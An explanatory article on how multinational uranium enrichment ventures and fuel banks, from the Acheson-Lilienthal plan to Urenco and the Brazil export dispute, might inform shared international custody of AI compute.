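# Multinational uranium enrichment plants and fuel banks as models for shared custody of AI compute

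## Uranium enrichment, AI compute and the problem of shared custody

A multinational enrichment plant is a nuclear fuel factory that several states own together. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium jointly, and their venture became the company Urenco. France led a second group, Eurodif, from 1973, and in 2007 Russia founded an enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia and offered foreign governments shares in it. A fuel bank is a reserve of reactor fuel that a state can buy from if its usual suppliers cut it off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, owns one in Kazakhstan that holds about 90 tonnes of uranium.

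Each of these is an experiment in shared custody, though some are less committed than others. Under shared custody, several states together own or control a sensitive asset, so that none may lawfully use it alone. Since about 2023, some researchers have proposed something similar for AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. How much they can learn from the nuclear record depends on how similar the two assets are, which is partly a matter of physics.

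### What an enrichment plant does

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, a lighter isotope (a variant of the same element with fewer neutrons) whose atoms split readily enough to keep a chain reaction going. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Bomb designers want 90% or more because higher enrichment allows a smaller warhead. Specialists often cite 93% as ideal, according to the Belfer Center's *The Iran War*.

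The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by weight, and their weights differ by little more than 1%. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators chain many together and pass the richer gas from one to the next. An operator can go from 4% to 90% by adding more steps or by feeding the 4% material back in at the start, so the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

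Engineers count the effort in separative work units (SWU), and utilities buy enrichment by the unit, at a spot price of about $188 in August 2025. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of feed, turns out P kilograms of product and leaves W kilograms of depleted waste, known as tails. Write x_F, x_P and x_W for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Then

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x)).

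The function V is zero for an even mixture and grows as the material becomes purer in either isotope, so the formula measures how much sorting the plant has done. No uranium is lost, so F = P·(x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W) and W = F − P.

Producing one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural feed at 0.711%, with tails at 0.3%, takes the same total work whether enrichment runs straight through or stops at reactor grade and resumes later.

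| Step | Uranium fed in | Uranium out | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% to 4% | 218 kg | 24 kg | 128 SWU |
| 4% to 90% | 24 kg | 1 kg | 65 SWU |
| Whole job | 218 kg | 1 kg | 193 SWU |

Enriching uranium to power-station grade takes 66% of the work needed to reach weapon grade, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4% enrichment it has 24, so five-sixths of the uranium-238 has already gone. At 90% it has one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. The total is in line with the WISE Uranium Project's *Uranium Downblending*, which gives 226 tonnes of feed and 200,000 SWU for one tonne at 93% with the same tails.

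A state in a hurry could complete the second step with less work than the table shows. The step takes 65 SWU because the operator strips the leftover uranium down to 0.3% U-235. An operator with LEU to spare could stop at 2%, using 44 kg of LEU instead of 24 to make the same kilogram of weapon-grade uranium with 34 SWU. For this reason *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, treats a stock of reactor-grade uranium as shortening breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough material for a bomb. Uranium already at 60% needs little further work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that Iran used about 55,330 SWU to produce its stock of 60% uranium and would need another 564, about 1% more, to enrich all of it to 90%.

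These quantities are tiny compared with commercial output. As a rule of thumb, one weapon takes 25 kg, which requires about 4,800 SWU to produce from natural uranium. A plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year could do this in about two days, not counting the time its operators would need to rearrange the pipes.

### Diffusion, the centrifuge and safeguards

Gaseous diffusion was the older industrial method. Operators convert uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pump it against a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 have a mass of 349 units, against 352 for the rest, so they move slightly faster and pass through more often. Each barrier can enrich the gas by a factor of at most 1.0043, the square root of 352/349, so a plant making reactor fuel needs more than a thousand stages, each with its own compressor and cooling. Such a plant fills enormous buildings, uses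 as much electricity as a city and releases that energy as heat, which makes it extremely hard to hide. An American reconnaissance satellite photographed China's plant at Lanzhou in 1966, and its camouflage pattern was visible in the image.

The gas centrifuge uses the same gas in a spinning cylinder. Its rotor turns at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, according to the Belfer Center, and pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall more strongly, so the gas near the axis becomes richer in uranium-235. One machine handles very little gas but separates it far better than a barrier does. A plant uses hundreds or thousands of centrifuges and needs roughly a fiftieth of the electricity per SWU that a diffusion plant does. A small one fits in an ordinary industrial hall. Iran Watch, which follows Iran's weapons programmes, considered scenarios for secret sites of three sizes after military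 strikes on the country's nuclear facilities. Once the centrifuges were in place, Iran might produce fuel for a small arsenal in less than a month if it could recover most of its enriched uranium. Without the old material and equipment, it could take several years.

The hard part, then, is getting the machines, and knowledge of how to build them spreads easily. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges in Soviet detention after the Second World War, returned to the West in 1956 and re-created the design from memory. Whoever controls the site of a diffusion plant more or less controls the capability, but joint owners of a centrifuge plant also have to guard the design, because a partner can take the drawings home and build another plant.

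States rely on safeguards to guard against misuse of known plants. These are the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA, and in the European Union also Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The operator declares how much uranium came in and how much went out as product and tails. Inspectors check these figures by weighing and sampling the material, install seals and cameras, and wipe surfaces to look for particles more enriched than the plant has declared. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that every state operating a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to make weapon material. Safeguards do not remove that capability, but are meant to detect misuse early enough for other governments to act. Inspectors cannot shut down a plant, and the accounting does not cover undeclared sites. Joint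 ownership was one way to add a stronger check.

### What AI compute is and who holds it

AI chips are mostly graphics processors and close relatives of them, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Analysts count them in "H100-equivalents", after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Companies install thousands of them in data centres and wire them together to work as one machine, which developers use to train models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development, in which software works through vast quantities of data, often text or images from the internet, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. After training, developers can run many copies of the model for users, again on AI chips.

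Sastry and colleagues consider compute the easiest technical ingredient of AI to govern. Large clusters are detectable, owners can deny people access to them, chips can be counted, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. An appendix explicitly compares compute with uranium. Model weights have none of these properties, and whoever copies them has the model. Stealing a kilogram of highly enriched uranium leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft.

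*Geopolitics of AI*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, puts 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The 72% is based on customs and production data. Two other papers give similar American shares, but both take them from the same Epoch AI survey of large clusters, so they provide little independent confirmation. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the United States about three-quarters of advanced AI clusters, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives 75%, 15% and 5%.

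Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for those is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of all China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chips can be counted in principle, but that range is very wide for a quantity that inspectors might one day have to certify. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses the compute it gets without something like a rule requiring sellers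 to identify their customers.

The owner, the host and the user of a chip are often three different parties. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that a data centre Microsoft builds in Kenya is still largely a foreign operation, and Kenya would not automatically control the models trained there. It could tax and inspect the site, and insist on local partners or on keeping data in the country.

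A tonne of LEU is still a tonne of LEU after ten years in a warehouse, but a jointly owned stock of chips shrinks relative to everyone else's unless the partners keep buying. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Even a determined state can end up far behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

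### Why the idea is under discussion now

Interest in joint control has grown with worry about the pace of AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to coordinate the pace of their most advanced work and on governments to cooperate. The same month, the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a channel for warnings about AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to carry notices of, for example, an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, and did not expect talks on comprehensive governance. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military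 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described new friction around that meeting over American limits on chip exports. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain the technology, Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A warning channel leaves each country in full control of its own hardware, and on this evidence neither is close to offering more. The pressure to pool compute comes mainly from states that have little of it. Abecassis and colleagues argue that mid-sized economies must choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and falling behind, and that a joint programme is the only affordable way to avoid both.

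### Four questions for a jointly held asset

Any institution that holds such an asset for several partners has to settle who makes decisions, who receives the output, who knows how the machines work, and what the host state or the largest partner can do on its own.

Decisions depend mostly on voting rules. Under a unanimity rule, any one member can stop a decision. A blocking minority is a shareholding too small to pass decisions alone but large enough to stop certain ones. Both protect small partners from a large one, but they also let one reluctant partner delay everyone else, which does more harm when the equipment falls further behind newer models every few months. The scope of the votes matters too. A partner that can veto the budget but has no say over enrichment levels or customers has much less than full control.

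Partners in a uranium enrichment plant can divide the tonnes it produces by shareholding, sell them on contract, or keep some as an assurance of supply for states whose usual suppliers cut them off. Computing time can also be divided, but not stored. Every partner could hold a complete copy of a model's weights, so members of a compute consortium would have to ration access to something that costs almost nothing to copy.

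The partners have conflicting interests over technical knowledge, because a member who understands the machines can check what the operator does with them but can also copy them. The nuclear industry got around this with sealed supply, or the "black box", which lets others own or use the machines without learning how to build them. Members of a compute consortium would start in roughly that position whatever their treaty said, because so few companies can design or make advanced chips. Their secrets would be the model weights and training methods.

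Founding documents are least informative about what the host can do alone. A treaty can forbid seizure, but the police, customs service and electricity grid answer to the host government. A transit state, which the asset or its output must cross to reach a user, has a weaker version of the same power. The largest partner may have similar power without controlling any territory if it supplies the money, technology or export licences. For compute, Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit percentage of world supply would give its holders leverage if they could credibly take it offline. Cutting off compute would also take effect faster than cutting off uranium, because a reactor can usually run for a year or more on the fuel already in its core, while a data centre stops when the host cuts the power.

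## 1946–1969: plans for international ownership of nuclear plants

The first detailed plan for shared custody of nuclear plants came in 1946 from the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs. American officials did not expect the monopoly to last, and in November 1945 President Truman had joined the prime ministers of Britain and Canada in calling for international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee to work out what this should involve, and the committee gave the work to five consultants. They were David Lilienthal, who ran the government's Tennessee Valley Authority, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

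After seven weeks of work, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious scheme, in which each country would run its own plants, promise not to build bombs, and let inspectors check. Historians call their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants' main argument was that the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of the same steps. A country could lawfully enrich uranium under inspection, and only its promise would stop it from continuing to weapon grade. Other countries would know this, and the fear that a neighbour was cheating would give them a reason to cheat first.

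The consultants also doubted that anyone could do the inspecting well. Inspectors would have to know as much as the operators, because they could not search effectively for a plant that used a process they had never heard of. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. They expected good scientists to find the job too dreary and local people to resent being questioned by foreigners. Seals, cameras and particle samples now do much of what those 300 people would have done, but technology can't as easily overcome resentment of foreign inspectors. Modern safeguards on nationally owned plants are close to the system the consultants advised against.

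In its place the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own and run all "dangerous" activities. An activity counted as dangerous if its facilities, as built or after small alterations, could supply the raw material for a bomb, produce the enriched uranium or plutonium, or make the weapon itself. That covered uranium mines, enrichment by any method then known, reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies would keep the rest under licence, including small research reactors and some power reactors. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, mixed with other isotopes so that it would not readily work in a bomb. Making that fuel would generate power, so the consultants expected about half of all atomic electricity to come from the Authority's plants.

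Ownership would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority could lawfully enrich uranium, any other enrichment plant would be a violation, and nobody would need to work out what its owner intended. The Authority's staff would also develop the technology, so they would know what to look for, and the work would attract better people than policing would.

The scheme depended on reliably separating safe activities from dangerous ones, and the consultants warned that new discoveries would change which activities were safe. They acknowledged that a country could remove the denaturant, but thought this would take a fairly complex installation and a lot of skill. For uranium, that installation is an enrichment plant, and centrifuges have since made such plants much easier to hide.

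The Acheson–Lilienthal Report left it mostly to the negotiators to decide who would control the Atomic Development Authority. It suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee the Authority roughly as committees of Congress oversee American agencies, but it did not propose a voting rule.

### What would stop a host from seizing a plant

In 1946 the large American nuclear plants were all in the United States, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Other countries could either rely on American good intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The consultants wanted to end this situation, but they accepted that the Authority could not defend a plant against the army of the country it stood in, and that a UN guard would be little more than a token.

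The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, with a "strategic balance" fixed in the founding charter. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize similar plants on theirs. The Authority would keep stockpiles small and, where possible, too dilute for bombs, and would design its plants so that nobody could quickly build up explosive material. The consultants estimated that a government would then need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. Other countries would see the seizure and have that time to respond.

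The response to a seizure might well be war. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for the US Congress, quotes a scenario from one member of the group in which the ruler of an imaginary Ruritania sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff. The other member countries attack Ruritania with conventional weapons, starting with the seized plant. So the deterrent was what other governments could do in the time available, and the Authority itself would only have raised the alarm.

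Dispersal also had an economic drawback, because the Authority would have to choose the country for each dangerous plant on strategic grounds, even if another country needed the electricity more. The host country could pick the site within its borders and would receive the power.

The rule works best for countries that host a plant. The consultants claimed only that no *major* power would need to feel insecure, and a small country without a plant would still depend on its larger neighbours to act. The warning could also be much shorter than a year if a government had secretly prepared to rearrange the machines and build the bomb. Those steps would account for most of the delay, because a large modern plant would need only days to do the separative work for one weapon. No government has ever adopted the rule for enrichment plants, so there is no record of how a host would behave under it.

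The balance between countries would also take years to reach. The consultants wanted the United States to remain relatively secure if the plan collapsed halfway, so they proposed that it hand over knowledge and plants in stages. They did not say when the United States would have to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee worried that even the information needed to begin talks might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

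### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, which he did on 14 June 1946 in the speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Baruch kept the Authority and the worldwide distribution of plants, but weakened the Authority's control over mines to "dominion", which did not necessarily mean ownership. According to Wu, mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership.

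Baruch's larger change was to add penalties. He listed five offences, including possessing a bomb and seizing one of the Authority's plants, and wanted governments to fix the punishments in advance. The UN Charter let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto such punishments, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto for violations of the atomic agreement.

He argued that warning alone was not enough. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but once the Authority had put plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants out therefore made quick punishment more important. American officials also thought the most likely violator was the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and they expected Moscow to veto any punishment.

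Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions as politically unworkable. They had reason to, because the United States had supported the Security Council veto when governments drafted the UN Charter a year earlier. The Truman administration was unwilling to let other countries order American troops into a war.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June by proposing a different sequence. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish its own violators. Meanwhile, a committee would study how to check compliance.

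The two governments disagreed first about timing. Truman told Baruch not to give up the American weapon until he was sure that nobody else could arm. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces, so the bomb was central to American defence. The Soviet government thought the plan one-sided, because the Authority would begin by surveying and taking control of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, while the Americans kept their bombs until an unspecified stage. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. In July 1946, while the talks were under way, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini in the Pacific.

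The voting rule was at least as hard to settle. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have had to accept the decisions of a majority that usually sided with Washington, and it could reasonably expect to lose any vote that mattered to it. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, says the majority "clearly belonged to the United States". The votes support that claim. On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In 1948 the General Assembly backed the majority's plan by 40 to 6.

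The Soviet Union also objected to international ownership itself. Gromyko called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", arguing that foreign managers would interfere in a country's internal affairs. In September 1947 the Commission's majority tried to address this objection in its second report, which described ownership as a trust that the Authority would hold for all member states jointly. The treaty, not the Authority's staff, would set the distribution of plants and stockpiles, and the Authority would have to agree on locations with the countries concerned. This divided power more carefully than anything in Baruch's speech, but it did not change the Soviet position.

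It is still uncertain whether any compromise was possible. In 1947 the Soviet delegation offered periodic inspections of declared plants and proposed that the control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks American negotiators missed a chance to find out what that meant. The historian David Holloway is more doubtful in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, written for the Wilson Center. He describes cables showing that in November 1946 Stalin personally approved a Soviet call for permanent international inspection, a few weeks after a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the delegation seemed to oppose all verification. But Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

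If Gromyko was right, no voting rule could have saved the plan, and we can learn little from its failure about whether international ownership could work. The dispute over the majority is still informative, because it would have arisen even if both governments had been sincere, and writers on AI who cite the Baruch Plan would have to solve it. By the time the United Nations suspended the talks in November 1949, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

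### The uranium bank in the IAEA Statute

President Eisenhower revived part of the idea in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and bomb-usable material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store it and supply it for peaceful uses. Each contribution would leave less material for weapons. Governments would keep their mines, enrichment plants and remaining bombs, so they would give up far less than under Baruch's plan.

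The IAEA began work in 1957 with a Statute that included this banking function. Article IX lets members make nuclear material available to the Agency, which can pass it to other members for approved projects. A contributor cannot reserve its material for a particular project. The Agency must protect the material it stores against forcible seizure and distribute it so that no country or region holds a large concentration. The Statute thus kept the 1946 dispersal rule, but only for material the Agency stored. The rule also had a large loophole, because a contributor could keep its material in its own stores until the Agency asked for it.

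The United States offered the Agency 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg, but very little of it passed through the Agency. One of its first supply deals, in 1959, was for three tonnes of natural (unenriched) uranium from Canada for a Japanese research reactor.

The IAEA had little to offer as a fuel bank because its largest contributor, the United States, sold the same fuel directly on terms at least as good. From 1955 the United States signed direct agreements with dozens of governments, often adding help with a research reactor. Direct sales let it choose its customers, set its own conditions and inspections, and win business for American reactor makers. Buyers avoided needing an international board's approval as well. Some governments, notably India's, also objected to the IAEA's safeguards as unfair to countries without weapons. Euratom made its own agreement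 with the United States in 1958, under which it would do its own inspecting.

### American dominance of enrichment

By the late 1960s the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium that power stations outside the communist countries used. It had built three huge diffusion plants for its weapons programme, at Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. In 1964 it began cutting production for bombs, which freed capacity for commercial customers. From 1969 foreign utilities could also send their own uranium to these plants and pay to have it enriched. Britain and France had built diffusion plants for weapons too, but much smaller ones. The Soviet Union did not yet sell enrichment to the West.

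Dependence on one supplier had mattered less while Britain and France were building reactors that ran on natural uranium. But American light-water reactors, which need enriched fuel, were winning orders in Europe, and West German utilities ordered two large ones in 1967. Buyers were committing to decades of enriched fuel, at prices and under conditions that Washington could change.

Several western European governments studied a joint diffusion plant in the 1950s, but gave up when the United States offered enriched uranium more cheaply than they expected to make it. The centrifuge improved their chances because it let them start with a small plant and add machines as demand grew. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had been developing centrifuges separately. In late 1968 they began talks on combining the work, which led to the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970.

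## 1970–1993: how the Treaty of Almelo divided control of Urenco

All three governments worried about depending on American fuel, and not only because of its price. The United States did not let its customers reprocess used fuel made from American-enriched uranium, that is, dissolve it to recover plutonium. Britain and West Germany wanted that plutonium for a new type of reactor. Dirk Bannink gives this as one reason for founding Urenco in his 2020 history for the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre critical of nuclear power.

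Britain also had a diplomatic motive. Harold Wilson's government was trying to join the Common Market and hoped advanced technology would help its bid. According to *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a study of then newly released official papers, the government limited the partnership to the Netherlands and West Germany in order to weaken French leadership in Europe and loosen the ties between Paris and Bonn.

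West Germany would have had trouble building a plant alone. The agreements that restored its sovereignty in 1954 barred it from making nuclear weapons and, by Bannink's account, from holding uranium enriched above 2.1%, which is too low for most power reactors. West Germany was also still negotiating to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The Dutch programme was short of money, and in December 1968 all 70 centrifuges in its test plant imploded at once. The Dutch government hid the accident from its future partners while negotiating with them.

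### The treaty, article by article

Ministers signed the treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it came into force on 19 July 1971. Her Majesty's Stationery Office published the official English text as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971). Under the treaty, companies own and run the business, while a committee of governments decides matters that could spread nuclear weapons or upset the balance between the partners.

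Under Article I(3), each government or a company it nominates may take an equal share in the joint enterprises, so each of the three partners owned a third. The British third belonged to British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state company, and the Dutch third to Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), in which the state held 55%. The German third belonged to Uranit, a company with industrial shareholders. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the utilities E.ON and RWE own that third today, so the German government supervises a company in which it holds no shares.

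Philips, Shell and other Dutch firms held 45% of UCN, the Dutch partner in Urenco, but they declined to pay for a large expansion in the late 1970s. The Dutch state paid instead to keep the country's equal share in Urenco, and by 1980 it owned 98.9% of UCN, according to *URENCO's Role In The Nuclear Fuel Chain* by Bannink, Diehl and Mariotte.

Article II creates the Joint Committee. Each government sends one representative with one vote, and Article II(2) requires every decision to be unanimous. The chair changes each year, and the governments split the administrative costs equally. Article II(5) lists the committee's business, which includes:

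- safeguards, the classification of secrets and security procedures
- any transfer of the technology outside the three countries, any licence to use it there, and any export of equipment or material, including enriched uranium
- the founding documents of the joint companies and any change in who owns them
- the sites of major plants
- royalties, and research programmes that the governments fund jointly
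- responses to technical or economic changes that affect the business, and questions from the companies about how to interpret the treaty

The committee can only advise on agreements with new partner countries, because Article IX leaves those to the governments acting jointly. During the early years it also approved any main contract clauses between the companies that had major financial implications. That power lasted until they had built 350 tonnes of annual capacity. (Urenco counts capacity in tonnes of separative work. One tonne is 1,000 SWU, and 1,000 tonnes a year is enough for about eight large reactors.)

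Article II(7) lets the committee issue directives that the companies must carry out. A directive has to follow from a decision, and a decision needs three votes, so no government can give the companies orders by itself. A single government can, however, block actions for which the companies need permission, such as an export or a new site. The list of matters that need permission does not include prices, the choice of managers, sales within the three countries or the origin of the uranium that customers send in for enrichment.

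This last gap caused trouble for the Dutch government. Urenco enriched uranium from Namibia, which South Africa occupied, although the UN Council for Namibia had forbidden the trade in 1974. The Dutch government, unlike its two partners, recognised the Council's authority. But it took no action, arguing that it could not know where the uranium came from because Urenco only processes material that its customers own. The Council took Urenco and the Dutch state to court in 1987. Namibia became independent in 1990, and Bannink reports that the case ended without a judgment, so no court ruled on how far an equal partner is responsible for what the joint company processes.

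Article III bars the partners from exploiting the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership or helping anyone else to do so. The ban covers only commercial use, which left Britain room for military work, and this later became contentious. A government that wants to start new research on centrifuges for commercial use must first offer the programme to the joint companies. If they do not accept within four months, it can go ahead alone, but it must offer them the results on fair terms and wait another four months before using those results.

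In return, the companies must try to meet every order from customers in the three countries, even if this means building new capacity. They are bound to meet an order if the customer's government or local firms provide whatever money the other partners will not. This is a stronger right to supply than a share of existing output, although it favours partners with money to spend.

Disputes go to the committee, then to the governments, and then, if one of them asks, to three arbitrators, who decide by majority with no appeal. A government cannot block the process by declining to name an arbitrator, because the president of the European Court of Human Rights can then appoint one. But Article VIII also lets any party refuse arbitration on security grounds, with no test of whether the objection is genuine. Arbitrators also could not break an ordinary deadlock, for example by ordering a government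 to vote for a sale, because they may only settle how to interpret or apply the treaty and the committee's decisions.

Article XV allowed any party to leave on a year's notice from July 1981, once the treaty had been in force for ten years. Under Article XVII, the duties on secrecy, peaceful use and safeguards continue after a departure until the governments agree on replacements. The ban on competing does not continue, so a partner that left could in principle have built its own commercial plant with machines it already understood, unless the exit talks prevented it. Bannink reports a prevailing opinion that one departure would end the whole treaty, and says that threatening to leave became a way of forcing decisions.

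### What stayed national

For its first two decades, Urenco was less integrated than its ownership suggests. Urenco Limited was a joint sales office, a sister company called Centec coordinated research, and the plants remained more or less national property. The Dutch pilot plant opened at Almelo in November 1970, and the British one opened in 1972 in a hall of the old diffusion plant at Capenhurst, in north-west England. The German pilot plant also opened in 1972, but the partners put it at Almelo, in the Netherlands, for political reasons.

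Each country also brought its own centrifuge. A minister told the British Parliament that the partners began pooling their knowledge in September 1971 (Hansard, 1972). In 1973 a Centec committee rejected the Dutch design, and the Dutch plant at Almelo went on with a German one. The plant remained the largest producer in the group for years. Bannink and colleagues compiled these figures, in tonnes of separative work a year, from annual reports.

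| Year | Total capacity | Almelo output | Capenhurst output | Gronau output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 75 | 40 | 20 | none | 60 |
| 1980 | 460 | 220 | 190 | none | 410 |
| 1985 | 1,500 | 780 | 480 | 50 | 1,310 |
| 1990 | 2,600 | 1,100 | 800 | 400 | 2,300 |

Germany owned a third of the business in 1980, but none of the production was on German territory, and ten years later only 17% was. The first commercial plant at Almelo, opened in October 1977, was a joint Dutch and German project. This arrangement suited both governments while they agreed, but it made German plans depend on Dutch licences and votes in the Dutch parliament.

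Public money covered most of Urenco's early costs. The company made no profit until 1983, because utilities ordered far fewer reactors than expected and the market had too much enrichment capacity. The Dutch government put in 1.2 billion guilders between 1970 and 1983, and the West German government had contributed 1.16 billion marks by 1992.

### The dispute over Brazil

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete nuclear industry, with reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. Brazil had a military government, had not signed the NPT and was fairly open about its interest in nuclear explosives, which it called peaceful. Urenco was to supply fuel, which would be its first large export order.

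The export to Brazil needed all three votes in the Joint Committee. The Netherlands gave its vote in March 1976, a month after Brazil and West Germany had signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Opposition then grew inside the Dutch government. A small coalition party threatened to bring down the cabinet, and the Dutch began asking for stricter terms. They were particularly worried about plutonium, which Brazil could recover from the used fuel and use in a bomb without any enrichment.

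By then the unanimity rule was working against the Dutch. The committee had already approved the sale, so changing its terms required a new decision and all three votes, and Britain and West Germany would not agree. Brazil also refused conditions it considered discriminatory. The Dutch still had some leverage because the order was too big for Urenco's existing plants, and their government could hold up the expansion of Almelo needed to fill it.

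Both partners responded by warning that they might let the treaty lapse in 1981, and West Germany added that it would have to build a plant at home if the Dutch did not decide soon. During Dutch coalition talks in 1977, the Labour party was reportedly ready to stop opposing the expansion in exchange for a delay in building nuclear power stations, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive. Those talks failed, and at the end of the year a new cabinet of Christian Democrats and Liberals accepted both the expansion and the sale.

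The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* of 7 February 1978 described Dutch leverage as "slight" because Britain and West Germany were willing to supply Brazil without the Netherlands. It added that the two countries could have claimed enormous damages if the Dutch had blocked Urenco's expansion. The Dutch parliament had approved the expansion the week before but demanded that Brazil accept firmer rules on storing plutonium by 1981. The CIA analysts expected Britain and West Germany to fill the order themselves if the Dutch kept resisting, even if that destroyed the consortium.

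On 4 March 1978, eight years to the day after the treaty was signed, 45,000 to 50,000 people demonstrated at Almelo against the expansion. Hansard (1978) records that later that month a member of the British Parliament asked Tony Benn, the energy secretary, whether he would veto the sale, and Benn replied that there was no need. It also records that another minister told Parliament in May that the four governments were still negotiating. At the end of June the Dutch parliament also approved the supply.

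The Dutch and Brazilian governments settled the matter in an exchange of notes on 1 September 1978, published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, as *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1978). The uranium and anything made from it would fall under the 1976 safeguards agreement, including its ban on explosive use. Any plutonium that Brazil recovered from Urenco fuel would go into storage under IAEA rules or, if the IAEA had none by then, under rules that the four governments would work out together.

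Brazil had already made the plutonium promise in January, as a British minister explained in Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*. The extra months of argument seem to have added little except a statement by the Dutch ambassador. The statement recorded an understanding that either an IAEA storage scheme or the governments' own would be ready before any reprocessing began, and that the governments would start on theirs at least two years ahead if the IAEA had not produced one.

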